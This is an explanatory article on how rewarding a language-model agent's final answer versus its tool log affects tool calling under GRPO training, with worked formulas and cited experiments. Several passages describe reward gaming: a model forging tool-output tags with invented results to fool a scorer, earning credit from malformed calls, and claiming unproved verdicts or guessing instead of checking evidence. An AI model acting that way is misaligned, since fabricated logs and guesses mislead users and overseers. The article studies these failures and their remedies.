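# Rewarding the Tool Log or the Final Answer: How the Choice Changes Whether Language-Model Agents Call Tools

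## What is the difference between scoring the answer and scoring the tool log?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns it learned in training. On its own it cannot look up today's news, and its long arithmetic is unreliable. The usual remedy is tool use. The model writes a request for a web search, a calculation or a crop of an image, and outside software runs it and returns the result. The model then continues writing with that result in its context. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods for getting a model to use tools into prompting, supervised training on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, which has become prominent since 2024.

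Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, largely determines what the model learns. When training a model to use tools, a developer can base the reward on the model's final answer or on the tool log, which records the calls that the software executed and what they returned. The choice has large effects. In several experiments, models that were rewarded only for right answers almost stopped calling their tools.

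### One attempt, from prompt to answer

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which a model must find the 50th Fibonacci number. The model writes that a simple loop will do, then writes a short Python program between tags that mark it as code. Outside software runs the program and inserts the output, 12586269025, into the text. The model then writes its final answer. If the program had crashed, the software would have inserted the error message instead, and the model could have tried again. The software repeats this cycle until the model produces a response with no tool call.

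A rollout is one complete attempt of this kind. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, end a rollout when the model emits an answer or stops generating, or when it exhausts a budget, in their case ten turns or 8,192 tokens. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution*, write the whole thing as a sequence:

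$$\tau = (I, q, a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction and $q$ the question. Each $a$ is something the model wrote, and each $o$ is what the tool returned in reply. The last action, $a_k$, contains the answer. In this notation the tool log is the list of pairs in the middle:

$$L(\tau) = \big((a_0, o_0), \ldots, (a_{k-1}, o_{k-1})\big)$$

A direct answer is the case $k = 0$, where the log is empty.

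### How a score changes the model

Most of the experiments on this subject use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and a scoring function gives each one a reward $r_i$. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

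Suppose an agent produces five rollouts for one question. Two end in the right answer and score 1, and three end in a wrong answer and score 0. The mean score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right rollouts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. A clip on the size of the change and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the updates small.

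*VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO in this form gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, regardless of how much the step contributed to the reward. A search query that found the decisive fact is therefore reinforced or discouraged as much as a pointless query in a rollout with the same advantage. Developers exclude the tool's output from the training loss because the model did not write it, and Lambert notes that the model would otherwise learn to predict what the tool returns. Training therefore acts on the decision to call a tool and on the wording of the call.

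The formula also depends entirely on score differences within the group. If all five rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Jayadas and colleagues write that this is true "however many of those rollouts were wrong". A reward can therefore train a model to use tools only if rollouts with tool calls tend to score differently from those without.

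### The two rewards, defined

A final-answer reward is a function of the question and the last action alone. A log-based reward takes the log as an input too, and may or may not look at the answer:

$$R_{\text{answer}}(\tau) = f(q, a_k) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{log}}(\tau) = g\big(q, a_k, L(\tau)\big)$$

By the definition of $f$, two rollouts that end in the same answer get the same final-answer reward, whatever happened on the way. The function $g$ can give them different rewards. *VeriCUA* (2026) moves away from the answer-only design because that design can't distinguish such rollouts. It trains a judge that assesses agents working in graphical interfaces, and the judge may either give a verdict at once or first call a probe to gather evidence. A reward for correctness alone would give a correct verdict the same score whether or not the judge called the probe. *VeriCUA* therefore adds a third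 input to its reward, a variable that equals 1 if the judge called the probe at least once and 0 otherwise.

A reward is log-based only if it is calculated from the log. *TRACE* (2026), which trains a search agent, records tool-call counts, repeated queries and reopened documents for every rollout, but uses them only as diagnostics. Its outcome reward is based on comparing the answer with the reference, plus a small component for formatting.

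*AgentTune* (2026), a software toolkit for training agents, offers both kinds ready-made. One of its functions compares the text of the answer with the reference and returns 1.0 for an exact match or 0.5 for a partial one. Another returns 1.0 if any message in the conversation came from a tool. Used alone, the tool function would give full marks to a rollout that ran one irrelevant search and then answered wrongly, so in practice developers tend to combine the two. *AdaReasoner* (2026), a system for reasoning about images, uses

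$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (\lambda_{\text{tool}} R_{\text{tool}} + \lambda_{\text{acc}} R_{\text{acc}})$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ depends only on the final turn and $R_{\text{tool}}$ averages a score from 0 to 4 over the turns that contain calls. That score covers the structure of the call, the tool's name, and the names and contents of the parameters. Other designs count calls, inspect what came back, or require a link between a logged result and the answer.

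### When the tool is also the checker

A search engine supplies information but doesn't check whether the answer is right. Other tools can check answers. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, a simulator measures how well a design performs, and a solver checks whether a schedule meets its constraints. The model can call such a tool during the rollout, and the training software can call the same tool afterwards.

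The developer can therefore compute the reward in two ways. Re-verification runs the checker on whatever answer the model submits. This is a final-answer reward as defined above, with the checker inside $f$, so a good answer gets full reward even if the model never tested it. The alternative is to take the score from the log, using the result of the model's own call. An answer the model never checked then gets no reward, because the log contains no result for it.

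Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MolAct*, trained models to modify molecules with tools that test chemical validity and estimate properties such as solubility. They compute the reward by re-evaluating the final molecule. An invalid molecule scores −1. Otherwise the reward is 0.8 times a task score, plus 0.15 times a structural-similarity score, plus a bonus of 0.05 for tool use. A model that calls no tools can therefore still score 0.95 out of 1. When the task is to raise LogP, a measure of how readily a substance dissolves in fat, the task score rises by 0.1 for every 0.05 of improvement, so an extra improvement of about 0.03 adds as much reward as the tool bonus.

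A made-up case shows how much the two rules can differ. Agent A checks three candidates, which score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and then submits the third. Agent B submits a single candidate, with a true score of 0.6, without checking it.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-verify the submission | 0.5 | 0.6 | Submitting the best candidate, checked or not |
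| Last logged result | 0.5 | 0 | Checking, and ending on a good result |
| Best logged result | 0.9 | 0 | Checking many candidates, with no care over which to submit |

Re-verification correctly ranks B's submission above A's, but training on that ranking unfortunately discourages checking. If A and B form a GRPO group of two, A's advantage is −1 and B's is +1. A's advantage applies to all of its tokens, so training makes its three checks less likely along with its poor final choice. If A had submitted its second candidate, it would have scored 0.9 and the signs would be reversed. Re-verification therefore rewards checking exactly when the model acts on the results.

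In a group of two with unequal rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so B's lead of 0.1 under re-verification counts as much as A's lead of 0.9 under the best logged result. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantages would be ±0.05 under re-verification and ±0.45 under the best logged result.

Rewarding the last logged result requires the model to run a check, but penalizes it for exploring after a success. A had scored 0.9, tried once more and dropped to 0.5. A model therefore has reason to stop at the first good result, or to recheck its best candidate at the end. The rule also doesn't tie the last check to the submission, so a model could check one candidate and submit another unless the developer compares the two.

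When the reward is the best result in the tool log, an additional check can never lower it. This scoring suits a search whose operator can take the best candidate from the log and ignore the submission. If the user receives only what A submitted, the reward overstates the submission's value by 0.4.

Versions of these rules are used in practice. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to write programs for graphics processors over several rounds of refinement, with a score for each round. Its developers first considered giving every round the best score in the rollout, but found that this ignores what each round contributed. Giving each round only its own score gave a weak early program no credit for leading to a strong later one. Their preferred rule credits each round with its own score plus later scores, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per round. Applied to Agent A, that gives 0.64 to the first candidate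 (0.2 + 0.36 + 0.08), 1.1 to the second and 0.5 to the third. The second candidate, which scored 0.9, gets about half of the total credit.

### Who writes the log

All of this assumes that the log shows what the tools actually did, which holds only if the environment writes it. In the Fibonacci example, the program and its output appear in one stream of text, separated by tags. Unless the software prevents it, a model can write an output tag itself and follow it with a made-up number. A scoring script that only checked the transcript for output tags would reward the made-up output.

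The remedy is to record the source of each message when it arrives. In the loop Lambert prints, the software runs the call and appends the result as a message with the role "tool", which is the role *AgentTune*'s function looks for. Jayadas and colleagues also use message roles, rather than positions in the text, to separate the model's tokens from retrieved passages.

Studies also differ on whether a call counts when the model writes it or only when the software tries to run it. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that can zoom into images and run code, classes a rollout as tool-using only if the software attempted to execute a supported call, so malformed calls don't count. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to use a calculator, counts every call the model emits. On questions that need the calculator, its tool reward gives 0.2 for emitting a call, 0.2 for calls that have a matching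 observation, and 0.6 for agreement with what the calculator actually computes. The 0.6 term is a good defence against invented results, but a model can still collect the first 0.2 with a malformed call that never runs the calculator.

### Why this is not the same as grading the reasoning

Log-based reward is related to process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, usually a line of written reasoning, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded that outcome feedback produces right final answers with less labeling, but that right reasoning needs process feedback or an approximation of it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested reward models trained with each kind of supervision on picking the best of 500 candidate solutions, and the process-supervised models did significantly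 better at every amount of training data.

In that line of work, a neural network called a process reward model scores each step. Lambert explains that the network usually learns from labels that mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, then predicts such labels for new text. *DeepSeekMath* used these predictions in GRPO, giving each token the sum of the normalised step rewards from that point on, and got better results than with outcome rewards. It also warned that about 20% of the labels in a carefully annotated public dataset of reasoning steps were wrong.

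A log-based reward needs no such prediction. The log records whether the solver ran on a given candidate and returned 0.5, and a few lines of code can look it up. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction between a learned verifier, which a model can game and whose judgements are opaque, and a programmatic check of a step. However, a log can show that a search took place but not whether searching was sensible at that point, which a process reward model at least tries to estimate.

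Fixed rules can also apply to written reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) has the model write its reasoning in a set structure, extracts specific claims by deterministic parsing, and tests each claim using rules, solver output or consistency checks. The reward is a weighted average of the results, with no learned judge. This reward still scores what the model wrote, and a model can write a true claim without calling a tool to establish it.

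## Why can a reward for the final answer teach a model to skip its tools?

A final-answer reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a tool call helps only if it makes a right answer more likely. If a model currently gets more answers right without its tool than with it, training makes it call the tool less often. This can happen even with an excellent tool if the model hasn't yet learned to use it.

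### The incentive in one formula

Take a single question and suppose that the model makes one choice at the start, to call the tool or to answer directly. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a direct answer is right, and $p_1$ the chance that the answer is right when the model calls the tool. The model calls with probability $q$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

$$J = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

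A neural network doesn't store $q$ itself. It computes a score $z$, called a logit, which can be any real number, and the logistic function turns that score into a probability: $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of this function is $q(1-q)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q(1-q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

Training moves $z$ in the direction of this gradient, which has the same sign as $p_1 - p_0$. The model therefore learns to call tools more often if calls currently raise accuracy and less often if they lower it.

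The factor $q(1-q)$ sets the speed of learning. It is 0.25 when the model calls its tool half the time, 0.09 at a 10% call rate, and about 0.02 at 2%. Updates are small when calls are rare because the model learns only from rollouts it produces. At a 2% call rate, a group of eight rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing any calls.

The same expression holds for GRPO, up to a constant factor. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a choice without tools, in which a model judges a computer program. The model can declare the program correct and receive a fixed reward without any check, or it can report a bug and supply an input that triggers it, which is rewarded only if the input works. The paper proves that, under a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a group of $n$ rollouts pushes the logit of such a two-way choice by an expected $(n-1)\,h(1-h)$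 times the difference in expected reward, where $h$ is the probability of one of the options. If that option is a tool call, this is the gradient above multiplied by $n-1$.

The reward formula doesn't penalize tool calls, and training can increase them. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found that on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, reinforcement learning raised the average number of executable calls from below one per rollout to about one, while accuracy rose. Training on outcomes alone can also produce too many calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), it increased a 7-billion-parameter model's turns with tool calls from 2.2 to 6.8, more than the study estimated the tasks could reasonably need.

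### How a model can lose a tool before learning to use it

The value of $p_1$ depends on the model's skill as well as on the tool. Suppose that direct answers are right 60% of the time. A well-formed call leads to a right answer 90% of the time, and a malformed one, such as code with a syntax error, only 10% of the time. Early in training, 40% of the model's calls are malformed:

$$p_1 = 0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.58$$

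Direct answers score 0.02 higher than calls, so training makes calls rarer. If the model had learned to cut its rate of malformed calls from 40% to 10%, $p_1$ would be 0.82 and calls would score 0.22 higher than direct answers. The two score equally when 37.5% of calls are malformed.

A model learns to use tools well mainly by calling them. At a call rate of 50%, the initial gap of −0.02 produces a gradient of −0.005. If the rate has fallen to 2% by the time the model's calls are worth 0.82, the gradient is only about +0.0043, so the large advantage of calling now raises the call rate more weakly than the tiny initial disadvantage lowered it.

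*DeepEyesV2* (2025) reports a similar sequence. Early in training, its model, which works with images, occasionally tried to write Python, but the code was often buggy or failed to run. The model gradually gave up code and answered directly after a short piece of reasoning. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, call the problem a "learning trap". They first trained their model on 7,500 worked examples, including many that zoom into images or select video frames, but standard reinforcement learning still taught it to bypass those operations. They blame early failures, which drew more negative feedback than ordinary text reasoning did, and training questions that didn't need the operations. The decline can be very fast, as in one run in *ParaVT* (2026) where tool usage fell from 2.5 to 0 by the seventh training step.

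A model may still keep using a tool even if doing so initially brings less reward than skipping it. Bottman and Oblomkov describe two competing effects of training: attempts become rarer, but they also become more successful. Their main experiments use logic puzzles, on which a model can take a guaranteed reward for an unproved claim or attempt an answer that is rewarded only if a checker accepts it. When the average reward for an attempt started at 95% of the guaranteed reward, honest answers fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. At 80%, every run collapsed. In a control condition, attempts were rewarded at random, at the starting model's success rate, so getting better did not increase the reward. Among runs where attempts started with a lower average reward than the claim, all nine control runs collapsed, while five of the nine matched runs with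 a real checker survived.

In the worked example the ratio is 0.58/0.60, or about 97%, which would be high enough for the model to recover if the puzzle results carried over. With 60% of calls malformed, $p_1$ is 0.42 and the ratio is 70%. The thresholds surely differ between tasks, but a model has a much better chance of recovering if its initial deficit is small.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that when each option's average reward is fixed, a plain gradient method eventually settles on the best option at any constant learning rate. It also notes that some more aggressive methods can commit to an inferior option without exploring enough. The guarantee doesn't help much here, because a tool's payoff isn't fixed. If $p_0$ stayed at 0.60 and $p_1$ at 0.58, skipping the tool would be the best option, and settling on it would be correct.

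The figure of 10% after a malformed call is also too low for some systems, because the model may be able to use the error message to try again. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), 39.4% of a trained model's correct responses to competition mathematics problems included code that had failed to run. In the example, raising the success rate after a malformed call from 10% to just over 15% would make calling the tool the better choice. A model that can repair its calls is therefore much less likely to learn to skip its tools.

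*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training on answer accuracy throughout with a curriculum that first rewarded correct tool use. In the second stage, which had no tool bonus, the curriculum model made about three to five calls per sample, while the model trained only on accuracy made about one. This fits the formula, since answer-based training favors continued tool calls when a model starts it with a high $p_1$.

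### The same comparison in a group of eight

GRPO never sees $p_0$ and $p_1$. It sees a handful of rollouts, such as these:

| | Rollouts | Right | Wrong | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5 | 3 | 2 | +0.20 |
| Tool call | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |

Four of the eight answers are correct, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The average advantage is (3 − 2)/5 = +0.20 for the direct answers and (1 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33 for the tool rollouts. The successful tool rollout gets a positive update, but the two failures outweigh it.

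A group this small is very noisy. If one more tool rollout had been right, the average advantage would have been about +0.09 for tool calls and −0.05 for direct answers. Over many groups, the noise averages out and the gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ determines the direction of the update. When rewards are only 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change that direction for a single question, but it changes how much weight different questions get.

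Every step of a rollout shares one advantage, so training also penalizes any good tool calls in the two failed rollouts. *PORTool* (2025) calls this "collateral unlearning" and derives conditions under which a GRPO update makes a necessary step less likely.

### Answers that are easy to guess

A model can guess the answer to a yes/no question with a 50% chance of success. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance of a right answer after flawed reasoning as

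$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to favour the right option even though its reasoning is flawed. Obviously wrong alternatives raise $s$, because the model can eliminate them without solving the problem.

Direct answers can earn more reward than tool calls when a failed call leaves the model with no answer to submit. Guessing alone doesn't give direct answers this advantage, since a model can also guess after an unhelpful search. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest at random. If it calls a tool instead, 40% of its calls are malformed and end the rollout without an answer. Well-formed calls settle the question 90% of the time and leave the model to guess at random otherwise.

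| Answer format | Direct answer, $p_0$ | Tool call, $p_1$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0.30 | 0.54 | +0.24 |
| Ten options | 0.37 | 0.546 | +0.176 |
| Four options | 0.475 | 0.555 | +0.08 |
| Yes/no | 0.65 | 0.57 | −0.08 |

The model's knowledge and its skill with the tool are the same in every row, but the yes/no format alone is enough to make skipping the tool earn more reward.

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an agent that watches live video and can zoom in, retrieve past events or wait. The agent can often guess a multiple-choice answer from a few coarse frames, and training with GRPO then discourages it from using its tools. In this case, a small penalty for visual data adds to the effect.

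Guo and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either dropped multiple-choice questions or rewrote them as open-ended ones. Their own experiments, which involve no tools, suggest that this may be more drastic than necessary. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two-option questions and tested it on ten-option ones. It scored 39.9% after training with the weakest wrong options and 47.0% with the strongest. Training on ten-option questions gave 50.1%, so strong wrong options closed most of the gap, even though the model had a 50% chance of guessing right during training.

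### Limits on turns and length

Tool rollouts are longer than direct answers because they also contain the call, the returned material and whatever the model writes about it. They therefore reach the turn or token limit more often. If the training software scores every unfinished rollout as wrong, this lowers $p_1$ and barely changes $p_0$.

Once the model has learned to call its tool properly, $p_1 = 0.82$. If the limit stops 30% of its tool rollouts, regardless of whether they were heading for a right answer, the measured success rate falls to 0.82 × 0.7 = 0.574. This is lower than the 0.60 for direct answers, so the reward now favors answering directly even though the model uses the tool well.

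*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) leaves rollouts that exceed the turn budget out of the advantage calculation. In the example, this would restore the comparison between 0.82 and 0.60. It also removes the penalty for using up the budget on tool calls, so it works best when the model has another incentive to finish.

GRPO can also favour short rollouts because its original form averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, so each token of a short correct answer gets a larger update than each token of a long one. Tool use still collapsed when Kim and colleagues used a loss that weights tokens equally across rollouts, so neither kind of length bias can be the whole explanation.

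### Questions the model already knows

If a model can reliably answer a question by itself, even a perfect tool call won't improve the answer, and a clumsy one can make it worse. Training should therefore discourage the call on that question, but the same update may also discourage calls on other questions, where the model needs them.

Suppose that a model's direct answers are right 95% of the time on familiar questions and 20% of the time on unfamiliar ones. With 40% of calls malformed, calling succeeds 61% of the time on the familiar questions (taking 95% for a well-formed call and 10% for a malformed one) and 58% on the unfamiliar ones. The gaps are −0.34 and +0.38. If the model could separate the two kinds of question perfectly, it would learn to call only where it should. If a single logit governed every question, and 60% of the training questions were familiar, the average gap would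 be

$$0.6 \times (-0.34) + 0.4 \times 0.38 = -0.052$$

and calls would decline everywhere, including on questions where they nearly triple the success rate.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and Bottman and Oblomkov found a case close to the shared logit. On their logic puzzles, before reinforcement learning, an update on one class of puzzle moved the verdict on the other class about as much as an update within that class did. In their programming task, the reward favoured bug reports on buggy programs, but the model flagged only 26% of held-out buggy programs after ten training steps because training on correct programs was pulling it towards the verdict "correct". In a single run on buggy programs alone, the model flagged 92%, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy. A training set in which every question needs a search could similarly teach a model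 to search for everything.

### Groups with identical rewards

A group of rollouts gives no signal when they all score the same, which happens most often on very easy or very hard questions. In groups of eight, if each rollout has a 5% chance of success, 66% of groups contain no right answer. If the chance is 95%, the same proportion contain no wrong answer. The model therefore often learns nothing about calling tools from a hard question that only a well-made tool call can solve.

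Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, measured how often tool calls receive no positive feedback. Their models could run Python, search the web or zoom into images, and used a tool in roughly 20–35% of rollouts during GRPO training. Among questions where the model tried a tool, all the tool rollouts failed on about 40%, compared with about 25% for direct rollouts. When all the tool rollouts for a question fail, their tool calls get a negative advantage if any direct answer in the group is right, and zero advantage if none is.

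Part of that difference probably comes from the size of the two sets. At a tool-use rate of 27%, a group of eight contains about two tool rollouts and six direct ones. If every rollout had an even chance of success, both tool rollouts would fail 25% of the time, and all six direct ones would fail less than 2% of the time. The figures therefore show how rarely a minority behaviour produces the success required to reinforce it, but not that tool calls were less accurate.

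Kim and colleagues discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones. This makes better use of each update, but a question that every rollout fails still contributes nothing.

### When skipping is right, and when it is a harmful guess

Skipping a tool is the right policy when even a competent call wouldn't improve the answer. Calls can also make the answer worse, for instance when a crop removes the relevant part of an image. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the harm that calls cause from the failures they correct. For models that crop and zoom, it finds that training reduced the harm more reliably than it produced lasting gains from corrections. A fall in tool use may therefore be an improvement.

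Skipping the tool is harmful when the model could have become more accurate by learning to use it, or when a user needs an answer based on evidence and gets a lucky guess. A model's average accuracy without the tool doesn't show when this happens. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly without the tool. The first knows the answers to 60% of the questions and gets the rest wrong, while the second has a 60% chance of being right on every question. If calling the tool gives a correct answer 82% of the time, the first model should call it only on the 40% of questions it would get wrong, which raises its accuracy to 60% + 40% × 0.82 = 92.8%. The second should call it on every question, which raises its accuracy to 82%.

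Early in training, both models' calls succeed 58% of the time. If the first model can recognise what it doesn't know, it gains 0.58 by calling on those questions, so a final-answer reward teaches it to call there. The second model loses 0.02 by calling on any question, so the same reward teaches it to guess. The reward can't correct this, because a remembered "yes" and a guessed "yes" both earn 1. Repeated sampling shows that the guesser is sometimes wrong, but GRPO compares its guesses only with the calls it makes now, and the rollouts contain no example of what a skilled call would achieve.

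Adding information from the tool log to the reward can change the comparison. *VeriCUA*, the judge that may probe a computer's state before giving a verdict, gets only one attempt at each state, so training can't compare a direct verdict with a probed one for the same state. Its reward gives a correct verdict +1.0 without probing and +0.7 with it, and an incorrect one −0.7 without probing and −0.3 with it. If probing leads to a correct verdict 90% of the time, skipping it gives a higher average reward only when a direct verdict is more than about 76% likely to be right. But with the early-training accuracies of 0.60 for direct verdicts and 0.58 for probed ones, the average rewards are 0.32 and 0.28, so even this reward would teach a model that is still bad at probing to skip it.

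## What happened to tool use when only the final answer was rewarded?

Rewarding only the final answer made tool calls almost disappear in some experiments and multiply in others. The drop was clearest when Kim and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about the three-dimensional layout of a photograph, such as whether a man is facing a baby or a dressing room.

### Spatial questions: fewer calls, higher accuracy

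Kim and colleagues started with Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter vision model that could already zoom in on images. To zoom, the model writes the corners of a box and specifies which image to crop, either the original photograph or an earlier crop. The software then adds the new crop to the model's context. The researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Mini-o3 on 1,200 spatial questions with a reward for correct answers. They tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions, and averaged accuracy over eight answers to each.

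Early in training, about 20% of rollouts used the zoom. By step 80 the tool-use rate had fallen to about 2%, while accuracy had risen from 54.5% to 59.2%. The same thing happened with 6,000 questions from another dataset, where the rate fell from about 40% to nearly zero, so the small training set wasn't the cause. Tool use also fell in a different agent that answered questions about medical scans and could call text recognition, object detection and several other tools.

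Kim and colleagues trained another copy of Mini-o3 with the zoom tool blocked during training and testing, to find out whether zooming mattered. They also tried a conditional tool bonus, and an entropy term in the training objective to encourage varied output.

| Training | Tool-use rate, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Final-answer reward, zoom blocked | 0% | 58.1% |
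| Conditional tool bonus | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Final-answer reward and entropy term | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Final-answer reward and entropy term, zoom blocked | 0% | 57.8% |

The first three accuracies are within two points of each other, so their order is uncertain. Kim and colleagues report no repeat training runs, and the automatic judge that extracts the model's chosen option disagreed with human checkers on 4.4% of 384 sampled answers. It is much clearer that accuracy was almost the same whether the model used the zoom tool in 2% of rollouts or in all of them.

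### Why the zoom fell out of use

Kim and colleagues hypothesise that direct answers are easier to optimise because zooming gives the model more chances to go wrong. To use a zoom, the model must produce a usable box, take in the extra image and combine what it shows with the rest of the scene. As the previous section explained, turn limits and length bias can't fully account for the collapse. But Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for rollouts with and without a zoom, so we can't tell from their results whether zooming was lowering the model's reward when zoom calls began to disappear.

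In the previous section's one-choice model, updates shrink as calls become rarer, so the call rate should fall fastest at the start if the gap between $p_1$ and $p_0$ is constant. Kim and colleagues instead describe a rate that stayed near 20% before its decline accelerated. One possible reason is that direct answering improved faster than zooming, because 80% of the early rollouts gave the model practice at it.

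Kim and colleagues found that the model's reasoning became more repetitive during training under both plain final-answer reward and the tool bonus. At step 40, they sampled 50 rollouts per question and measured how much the crops overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). The bonus produced about three times as many crops, but they were mostly of the same places, with an average overlap of 0.557 compared with 0.554 under plain reward.

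This finding motivated the entropy term. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. The weight of the term at step $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = 0.03 \times \max(0.9 - H_t,\ 0)$$

where $H_t$ is the current average entropy. The term switches off when entropy is above 0.9 and grows stronger as entropy falls below it. With this addition, crop overlap dropped to 0.494 and accuracy reached 62.9%, but the tool-use rate still fell to 3%. As a remedy, it improved the answers without keeping the tool in use.

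The entropy term helped only when the model could zoom during training. Kim and colleagues conclude that tools act as scaffolding, meaning that early crops expose the model to useful evidence and it later answers well without them. They support this with a run that applied the term for only the first 60 steps and scored 62.5%, nearly the full gain. However, blocking the zoom also disrupts a model that has learned to rely on it, which could explain the difference instead. Training with randomly placed crops would help separate the two explanations. The 62.9% may also be slightly too high, because it is the best score during training on the same benchmark.

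### Arithmetic puzzles: more use of a calculator

*Learning to Use Tools* found the opposite trend on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48 by writing (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). The study first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions that included calculator calls. It then applied RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

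Calculator calls rose from below one to about one per rollout. Over the same period, accuracy on 1,024 new puzzles rose from 35.8% to 56.6% after 100 steps and 60.7% after 200. Without the calculator, a model's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 50.6% in 100 steps. The lead of the model with the calculator therefore shrank from about nine points before reinforcement learning to six after 100 steps.

However, the worked solutions may have contributed to the rise in calls. When an original solution was right, the researchers added a calculator call at the end to confirm it. When a solution contained an arithmetic slip, they inserted a call that corrected it. A model that imitates these examples will often call the calculator after finding an answer that looks right. In a successful rollout for the puzzle above, the model worked out that 88 / 2 = 44 by itself before calling the calculator.

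Confirming calls like this appear mostly in rollouts that are about to succeed, so reinforcement learning can make them more common even if they change nothing. The six-point advantage suggests that calculator training helped overall, but it doesn't show how many of the additional calls helped.

### Competition mathematics: more calls than necessary

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tested models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters that could call a Python interpreter. Each model first learned to imitate worked examples, then trained on mathematics problems with a reward for right answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of turns with tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition.

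The researchers estimated how many calls the problems needed by sampling 1,024 attempts per problem from each model before reinforcement learning and finding the largest number of calls in successful attempts. All three models eventually made more calls than this estimate. The estimate may be too low, though, because the models solved fewer problems before reinforcement learning, and the ones they missed could require more calls.

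A second experiment gives better evidence of waste. The researchers continued training with a charge of 0.05 for each call in a rollout with a right answer. This makes the reward log-based, since the software must count the calls:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.05\,n & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls, up to a limit of 16. A right answer still earns 0.2 after 16 calls, so it always earns more than a wrong one. Under this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's turns with tool calls fell from 6.83 to 2.77 during training. In tests on three sets of problems, its average fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its average accuracy went from 51.9% to 50.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model also made far fewer calls, and its average accuracy rose slightly. The penalty therefore mostly removed calls that had contributed little or nothing.

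The study explains overuse by treating a call as worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the penalty for calling, measured in the same units as the reward. Final-answer reward sets that penalty to zero, so even a tiny gain justifies a call. Under the formula above, the first call is worthwhile only if $1.95\,p_1 > 2\,p_0$. If a direct answer is right 60% of the time, calling must raise that to more than 61.5%.

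This explains why nothing held the number of calls down, but it doesn't fully explain why the number rose. A call that neither affects success nor is correlated with it gets no reinforcement on average. Useless calls can still become more common if they tend to occur in the same rollouts as useful ones, because GRPO and DAPO reinforce the whole rollout.

### Tasks that can't be done without tools

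Rewarding only the final answer is much less likely to discourage tool use when a direct answer has almost no chance of success. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and edit a shop's or airline's database. The completed task serves as the final answer, so an agent earns 1 if it completes the task correctly and 0 otherwise, regardless of which calls it made. It can't succeed without calling a tool unless the right outcome is to change nothing.

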